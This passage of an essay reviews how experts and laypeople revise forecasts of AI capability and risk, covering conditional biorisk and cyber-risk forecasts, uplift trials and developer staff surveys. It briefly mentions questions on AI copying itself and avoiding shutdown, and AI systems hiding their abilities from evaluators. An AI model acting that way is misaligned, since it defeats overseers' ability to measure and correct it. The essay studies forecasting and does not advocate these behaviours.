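*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order, with ten problems of each kind. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

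Participants carried their opinion of the assistant into the next task. If they had finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so they were slow to correct a misleading first estimate. Their estimates also influenced whether they accepted the assistant's answers.

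Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would start afresh with each task. That seems too strong, because a system that does one thing well may be more likely to do another well, and participants had no other information about this system. In this experiment, though, carrying an opinion over was misleading, because anyone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right on pictures always went on to a task where it would get 30% or 60%.

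None of these six studies included AI regulators. The officials judged social programmes and tax letters, and the people who judged AI were mainly online participants and parents. Regulators might do better, since they can consult specialists who know that a system may fail at simple things and succeed at hard ones. But general research training may not be enough for reading margins of error well, since Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between researchers' and policymakers' biases.

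## AI risk estimates that depend on a supposed test result

Researchers have also questioned biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, mostly about test results that AI had not yet achieved. Each specialist first estimates how likely a disaster is, and then how likely it would be if an AI system reached a certain score. The second estimate is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event assuming another has occurred. Researchers don't have to wait for the result, so they can ask about several at once, including some that may never happen.

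Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will pass a difficult hacking test this year. The expert puts the risk of a major attack on a power grid next year at 2% overall and 6% if a system passes the test. Out of 1,000 possible futures, a system passes in 200, and 12 of those (6%) include an attack. An overall risk of 2% means that 20 of the 1,000 futures include an attack, so the other 8 must be among the 800 where no system passes. The expert's estimates therefore imply a 1% risk if no system passes.

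| Supposed result | Risk of attack | Odds | Odds divided by today's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system passes | 6% | 0.064 | 3.1 |
| Result unknown (today) | 2% | 0.020 | 1 |
| No system passes | 1% | 0.010 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the expert's implied likelihood ratios. A pass has a ratio of 3.1 because it happens in 60% of the futures with an attack and 19% of those without one.

Researchers can also divide the odds after a pass by the odds after a failure, which gives 6.3. This ratio equals the likelihood ratio of a pass divided by the likelihood ratio of a failure, and it measures how much the expert's estimate depends on the test result. An expert who considered the test irrelevant would have a ratio of 1.

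### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, used this design in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

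In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put this risk at 0.3%. Specialists also estimated the risk supposing that AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems in laboratory work. The median then rose to 1.5%, which multiplies the odds by 5.1. Some other supposed abilities raised the median estimate by a similar amount.

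These figures limit how likely a typical specialist can have thought the test result was. If one person held both median views, they could give the result a probability of at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. (This assumes that the 0.3% covers futures with and without the result.)

AI reached that result sooner than the panel had forecast. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that AI outperforms 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. This is not quite the same as matching the best team, but NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* also describes models from several companies as performing at expert level in biology.

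A specialist who stood by both answers should therefore have moved to about 1.5%. If the researchers had asked only for the overall risk, they would have recorded 0.3% without learning that this figure depended on slow progress in AI. The conditional question separated what the specialists thought AI would soon be able to do from what they thought such an ability would mean. Their mistake about how soon AI would gain the ability does not make them wrong about the risk it would bring.

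The 1.5% is still deduced from earlier answers, and the specialists may not have believed it once the result arrived. The panel was also forecasting the risk in 2028. An early result leaves more time for AI to become more dangerous, but also for governments and companies to add safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a similar question about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak after seeing the trial's actual results. The forecasters said they would double their estimates if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Because the probability is so small, doubling it implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.

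By the time of the second study, AI had already done well on the virology test, so the forecasters may have included some of that danger in their starting estimates. This could explain the seemingly odd result that supposing success in a laboratory raised risk estimates less than supposing a high score on a test about laboratory work.

### From a benchmark score to expected damage

The biosecurity panel had to judge in one step how a test score would affect the risk of an epidemic. Two papers from December 2025 break the path from score to harm into several steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. Researchers at SaferAI,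 a research organisation, led both papers.

For each kind of attack, the researchers multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. They estimate each factor first for a world without useful AI, then for one where attackers have an AI system of a certain ability. The following numbers are invented.

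| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $48 million |

Together, the two changes in the table multiply the damage by 2.4, though neither is large on its own. The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because in the model, failing at any step ends the attack.

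The researchers defined the AI's ability using two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with each task's difficulty measured by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. At the time, the best systems solved 55 to 60% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

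The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, an expert had to assume that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten, and that attackers had full access to the system. The expert then estimated the factor in question, such as the chance that a criminal group could write a certain kind of malware.

Experts gave these estimates under the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

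1. Each expert works alone and gives a first set of estimates, with reasons.
2. The experts meet to discuss their differences. In the cyber study, forecasters with strong track records led the meeting.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The researchers combine the second set.

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The researchers then simulate the risk many times, using one expert's estimates for all the factors in each run, so that disagreements between experts widen the final range of results.

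The two rounds are also a before-and-after record, but they measure the effect of a discussion. No test result arrives between them.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The work is slow. One scenario had ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates twice. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses.

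For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each one. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

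Some individual answers were anomalous. One human expert, who had apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI, gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task associated with one factor. Taken literally, this means that a system able to solve only the easiest task would help attackers as much as one able to solve the hardest. The expert may have concluded that the benchmark has nothing to do with the factor, or may have been tired of filling in forms. Only the expert's written reasons could show which, because the estimates would be the same in either case.

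The simulated experts sometimes predicted that an AI system would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates, taken together, rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the humans saw all five tasks at once. An expert who sees an ordered list may feel that their estimates should rise with difficulty, whatever they believe about any single task.

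The two scenarios in which current AI appeared to reduce the damage, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, had a similar problem. Some of the simulated experts' reasons supported a reduction, because they expected AI tools to mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave much narrower ranges than the original figures had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises.

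The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely $100,000 but could be anything from $10,000 to $1 million, which gives a mean of $235,000. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $110,000 for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $50,000 and $200,000, the mean falls to $115,000. AI then appears to cut the damage per attack by about half, even though the expert's best guess is that attacks will be slightly worse.

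Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparison between groups seems to justify that caution, since replacing nine people with a language model can change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

### Which result would change the most minds

Before its work on biology, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would do most to settle disagreements about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project from spring 2023 with 22 participants. Half were worried about AI and half were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried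 group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

During those weeks, participants also proposed and discussed questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. It is the average fall in entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for medical tests, with each answer weighted by how likely the person thinks it is.

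Someone who puts the risk at 20% (0.722 bits of entropy) might see a 25% chance that an AI system will fail a safety test. They would raise their estimate to 50% (1 bit) if it fails and lower it to 10% (0.469 bits) if it passes.

expected entropy = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.469 = 0.602 bits

value of information = 0.722 − 0.602 = 0.120 bits

A question that settled whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the maximum of 0.722 bits, so this test is worth 17% of the maximum. The table compares the test with two other questions for the same person. The figures in the last row come from the researchers' own example, about whether AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

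| Supposed event | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System fails a safety test | 25% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Very alarming but unlikely event | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

The alarming event would raise the person's risk estimate from 20% to 90%, but the person gives the event only a 1% chance of happening. Asking about it is therefore worth little more than asking about the much weaker evidence in the last row. A regulator should still prepare for such an event, because value of information measures what a question is worth before anyone knows the answer.

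Even each participant's most informative question scored low on this measure, with a median of 5% of the maximum among the worried group and 10% among the sceptics. Many popular topics, including whether the US government would require tests of AI before release, scored zero for the median person in both groups.

Each group's highest-scoring question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group, it was whether certain AI safety researchers would become less worried. These questions may be informative because the answers will reflect everything those people have learned by 2030, but the questions don't specify which evidence to look for.

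A question about an AI evaluation most reduced the expected disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a worried person and a sceptic.

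For a typical pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%.

| METR's conclusion | Sceptic's risk | Worried participant's risk | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (2023) | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| AI doesn't have them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR found the abilities, this pair would disagree more. They expected the gap between them to shrink on average, by about 1 point, or 5%, only because they thought a reassuring result was more likely, and that result would lower the worried participant's estimate.

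The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly to the discovery, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought the discovery had only a 1% chance of happening. The median member of the worried group would have stayed at 25%, but some members would have become more worried, because dangerous AI had arrived early, and others less worried, because the testers had caught it in time.

Both reactions make sense because a conditional forecast includes everything the forecaster would infer about the world from the supposed event. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about regulation, which might reduce the risk but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for a government to act. So someone whose risk estimate rises when they suppose that a law passes may still think the law is a good idea.

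The institute began another project in 2022 to find informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. A panel of eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale while governments failed to respond, had only 6% of the maximum possible informativeness.

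### Whether people would revise as they said

A conditional forecast is partly a prediction about the forecaster's own mind, and people may be bad at making such predictions. Doctors told Wortzman, Holgate and Morgan how CT would change their use of other brain scans, but they predicted poorly. In the experiments described earlier, many people didn't revise their beliefs at all when they saw a real result.

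An actual event also has details that the question left out. An expert asked to suppose that AI passes a virology test has to average over all the ways this could happen. If the test questions turn out to have been in the model's training data, the expert can reasonably revise their risk estimate by less than they said they would. But someone who doesn't want to change their mind can usually find a detail to justify not doing so.

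People can also change their minds because of events that nobody asked them about. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the 2023 project, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. If a developer wants to know whether a test result would persuade sceptical regulators, the regulators' predictions of their own reactions could be badly misleading. But a risk model needs accurate estimates of the risk itself. An expert who says a certain score would mean a 1.5% risk may be correct, even if they later see the score and refuse to believe it.

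If people write their forecasts down in advance, others can at least see such a refusal and ask for the reason. Researchers would have to question the same people again after the event to check how often this happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing so when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### Whether experts can put probabilities on AI risk

A more basic objection is that experts have no reliable basis for these numbers. Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data connect benchmark scores to the factors in their model, and that many of the figures for attacks without AI are also uncertain because neither criminals nor victims publish full records.

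*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, addresses this problem. European rules for advanced AI call for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the report finds no agreement on what that is. Since the 1970s, engineers have calculated the risk of nuclear accidents by listing the ways a reactor can fail and estimating the probability of each. This works when the failures can be specified in advance, but general-purpose AI can fail, or help an attacker, in ways nobody has listed, and its errors may be hard to notice. Another obstacle the report identifies is that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

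Jackson and colleagues want to combine quantitative models with independent evaluation, more disclosure and institutions that keep the models up to date. They do not oppose the method, and Murray is a co-author of their report.

Murray and colleagues reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word. If an expert says that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from ransomware, nobody can show that the expert was wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays the same, the people who built it have to explain the error. Numbers also let two experts find the exact step on which they disagree. A company that limits what its AI may be able to do, without estimating risk, is still judging that the risk beyond that limit is too high.

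The argument about being proved wrong is convincing for ransomware, because there are many attacks every year, but much weaker for rare disasters. If the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, hardly favouring either estimate.

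Even with ransomware, AI systems and attackers' use of them change at the same time, so a rise in damage is hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues therefore hope to publish predictions for experiments in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI. The results would test the model's link between a benchmark score and the help a person gets from AI, but not its estimates of how many criminals would use that help.

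They also try to show that experts' judgements contain some knowledge. They gave one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and the figures were for attacks without AI. Specialists have experience of those attacks, but nobody has comparable experience of attackers using an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

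Agreement between experts is a weak substitute for data, because the experts can all make the same mistake. For example, they might all trust the evaluations too much. If an AI system hides its abilities, or the testers fail to bring them out, its benchmark score will be too low, and so will every factor in the risk model that depends on the score.

One compromise is to have assessors place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. Murray and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that does this. Using bands seems more honest about how little anyone knows, but even a fivefold rise can go unrecorded if it stays within one band, as with the ranges Boyle used with doctors.

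### Very small probabilities

Many of these estimates are far below 1%, and people have little practice distinguishing probabilities that small. Few could explain how the evidence for a risk of 0.3% differs from the evidence for 0.5%. Yet if the median biosecurity specialist had started at 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the implied likelihood ratio of the supposed virology result would have been 3 instead of 5.

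People can also start with an estimate so low that no realistic evidence would matter. One sceptic in the 2023 project put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to reach 1%. The sceptic may have meant only that the risk was negligible, as the doctors in the X-ray studies probably did when they wrote 0%, but a calculation has to take the number literally.

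A low starting estimate also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%. So the sceptics' small expected revisions do not prove that they were stubborn.

Asking people by what factor a result would multiply the risk avoids some of the difficulty. An expert may have good grounds for forecasting that an outbreak would become twice as likely without knowing whether the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%. But anyone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still needs to know the absolute risk.

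Splitting a risk into steps also replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones, which experts may find easier to judge, but errors in the individual estimates multiply. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. An expert who estimates 60% for each step will get about 8% for the whole attack.

Murray and colleagues ask experts about average damage, but they also warn that this probably underestimates the total when a few rare attacks cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such attacks separately.

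## Recorded changes of view after real AI results

Conditional forecasts concern results that nobody has seen yet. Researchers and companies have also recorded changes in people's views after real AI results, but they have seldom asked for people's initial views before the results arrived, so the records of those views are open to hindsight bias.

### Forecasters and the biology trial

The best record comes from a laboratory trial. METR (2026) explains that AI's high scores on virology questions had left it unclear whether a novice could use AI's help to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates.

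The participants worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

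| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Researchers choose figures like the one in the first row to decide how many people to recruit, so it isn't quite a belief. Still, everyone had expected AI to help, and it made no significant difference. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the results surprised many experts.

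The same 77 people had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, although the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters revised downwards. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.67.

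Forecasters lowered their estimates of how many novices could complete a full procedure for building a virus by much more than they changed their estimates for the outbreak. Most also lowered their forecasts for AI users in future repeats of the trial, though they still expected progress, with a median forecast of 7% completing the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The small revision to the outbreak risk seems reasonable, even though only 4 people in the AI group succeeded and a 27% success rate would have meant about 21. The risk from AI depends on how much it adds to what people can do without it, and the trial measured this poorly because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of about 2.25 that the forecasters had expected. When Hong and colleagues pooled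 all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, and again could not rule out a doubling. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the forecast was about 2028.

The trial may not have caused all of the change. Before answering the second time, the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, and no comparison group saw the forecasts without the results. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, 6 lowered their risk estimates, the same share (40%) as in the whole group. If surprise at the results had been the main cause, these 15 should have had less reason to revise. This is weak evidence, since the group is small and even the best forecasters may have expected too much of AI. The risk estimates also moved noticeably closer together, which could easily have happened because the forecasters saw what others thought.

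### What AI users believed about their own work

People in a trial also form opinions about AI as they use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) compared such opinions with a measured effect. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

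After the study, the programmers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The table converts every answer to the number of minutes a task would take with AI allowed if it would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
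| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI had slowed the programmers down, but they still thought it had made them faster. Their first estimate was 43 minutes from the measured result, and their second was 4 minutes closer. That is a weight of 0.09 on the scale Vivalt and Coville used for officials reading studies. The programmers based their second estimate on experience, before anyone told them the measured result, so the trial shows how little they learned from using AI. It does not show how they would react to evidence about it.

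Even the 4-minute change may not be real. The first figure combines forecasts for individual tasks, while the second is a single overall estimate, and people may answer the two kinds of question differently.

The programmers probably learned little from experience because none of them saw the same task done both with and without AI. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the difference between working with AI and working without it. The doctors in the 1970s who said what they would have done without a CT scanner couldn't observe the alternative either.

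Novices in the biology trial changed their opinions of AI between the second week and the eighth. Those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work itself doesn't explain the difference. The AI users' opinions moved towards the measured result, perhaps because failing at a laboratory bench is harder to overlook than finishing a programming task slowly.

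Neither finding necessarily applies to current AI. METR (2025) considered its finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed much more robust than the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold generally. The measured slowdown was 19%, with an error range of 2% to 39%.

A later trial, which began in August 2025, suggested a speedup instead. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both margins of error included no effect. METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up, but it bases this view mainly on talking to them because it considers the new measurements unreliable.

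Beliefs about AI had begun to affect METR's experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. These were probably the tasks and people that AI helped most, so the measured effect is likely to be too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. If researchers record people's opinions at the start of such a trial, they can compare them with later opinions and check whether people who expect a lot from AI are dropping out.

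### A shift with no new result

Recording a first estimate does not show why the second one differs. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard the same questions before and after an event lasting about an hour. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's case. Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections and questions, and the audience asked its own questions.

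The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. They chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, points |
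|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nobody at the event announced a test result, so the newcomers' answers shifted by 12 points in response to arguments alone. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. An official who attends a company's presentation of an evaluation hears arguments as well as scores, so a change in the official's views between surveys taken before and after the presentation could be due to the speaker rather than the evaluation.

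People less familiar with the arguments changed their views more, as one would expect if they were learning something. But social pressure could also explain this pattern, since it may affect newcomers more. Anonymous polling reduces that concern, but everyone had just spent an hour with a speaker whose opinion was stated in the book's title.

The audience had also chosen to attend. Their first estimates averaged 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who come to a talk with that title may be unusually willing to accept its argument, so the same talk might change sceptical officials' views much less, or annoy them.

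The averaging rule doesn't show that the audience was irrational, because it averages over everything a person might have heard, and these 89 people all heard the same talk. If the talk's arguments were better than they had expected, they would all be right to move in the same direction. For judging whether they were rational, their responses are therefore closer to one observation than to 89. The same applies to the biology forecasters, who all learned about the same trial.

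### Anthropic's staff surveys

AI developers are well placed to record what their staff think before and after testing a model, but the surveys published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cover only the period after staff had access to the model. Anthropic's policy is to ask whether each new model could automate AI research. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

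Anthropic included an "internal model use survey" in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A system card is a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Such surveys became more important as models began to pass the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous abilities.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, an internal survey of 16 staff became the main evidence. The most important question was whether the model could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. A "no" would be evidence that the model had not met the first part of the threshold, because a model that can't replace the most junior researchers can't replace all researchers.

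METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of 16 staff chose an answer higher than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. After these conversations, 15 people had given the lowest answer and one had never answered directly.

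This is a recorded change of view, but it followed a conversation with a colleague, not a test result. Because of who was contacted, the total could also only move one way. If some of the 16 misread the question, some of the 11 who gave the lowest answer may have misread it too, and nobody asked them to reconsider. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

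METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer, "below 50%", covered too wide a range. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low, and 16 such answers can't establish that. Like the ranges on Boyle's form, this range could also hide a large change of belief, such as a rise from 5% to 40%.

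The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read that the survey was one of the main inputs on whether the model required stronger safeguards, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, an option such as "below 1%", and a record of how long each person had used the model.

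The next survey had 18 respondents. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had the time before, but it did not hold any this time.

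| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Gave more than the most sceptical kind of answer at first | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Still did after a follow-up | None clearly; 1 gave no direct answer | No follow-up |

The first answers suggest that opinion inside the company hardly changed between the two models, although the final figures make the change look sharp. Comparing the first answers is still rough, because the two surveys may have used different wording for the choices and included different people.

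On average, staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic did not conclude that research was going four times as fast, partly because progress also depends on computing power. METR doubts that staff can judge such effects well, and cites the programmers' trial as a reason.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no staff survey among its contents. Anthropic judges whether the model has reached the threshold mainly from everyday use of the model in its own research. It also uses an index of benchmark scores and an internal test in which the model has to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85% on this test. Stating that figure makes the test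 more informative to outsiders than a survey, because they can see in advance which scores would count against the model having reached the threshold.

Anthropic's published ratings are also dated, so tracking changes in them does not depend on anyone's memory. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind as low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These ratings record a developer's view before and after real results, but they apply to different models. Nobody can calculate an implied likelihood ratio from "very low" and "low", because the estimate behind the words might have doubled or risen tenfold.

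### Views recalled after the change

Many accounts of changed minds have no earlier record of the original view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one such account in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and he gives the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason.

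There is no reason to doubt that Patel's view changed, and the new one is specific enough for others to check. But the account can't show how much any one result contributed. Suppose someone's estimate rises from 20% to 60% over a year in which AI achieves five surprising things, so their odds rise by a factor of 6. One result with a likelihood ratio of 6 would produce this change if the other four were uninformative, and so would five results with a ratio of 1.43 each. The person may sincerely name the most memorable result as the cause, but they can't observe what their estimate would have been without it.

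A change of view in the same year as a test result may have other causes, since people also talk to colleagues, use new models and notice others changing their minds. People who revise their forecasts sharply are also more likely to write about it than those who saw the same results and kept their view, so a collection of public announcements will make the results look more persuasive than they were.

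Surveys that ask about the past can have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks staff to estimate how much of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026, compared with a recalled 1.3 times for March 2025 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

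Respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so the steady rise may not show how their opinion of AI changed over time. Someone who believes that AI has improved can work backwards from today's figure to a lower one for last year without remembering what they thought at the time. The programmers' trial is another reason to treat the recalled figure with caution, although the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed.

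The forecast for 2027 will be more useful, because METR hopes to survey the same people again and will then have a record of what they expected beforehand.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group examined in the survey. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that they knew the published result of the programmers' trial and had lowered their estimates accordingly. They may also have overreacted to the trial, or AI may help less with their kind of work. Surveying the staff before the trial would have helped to separate these explanations.

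### Officials and regulators

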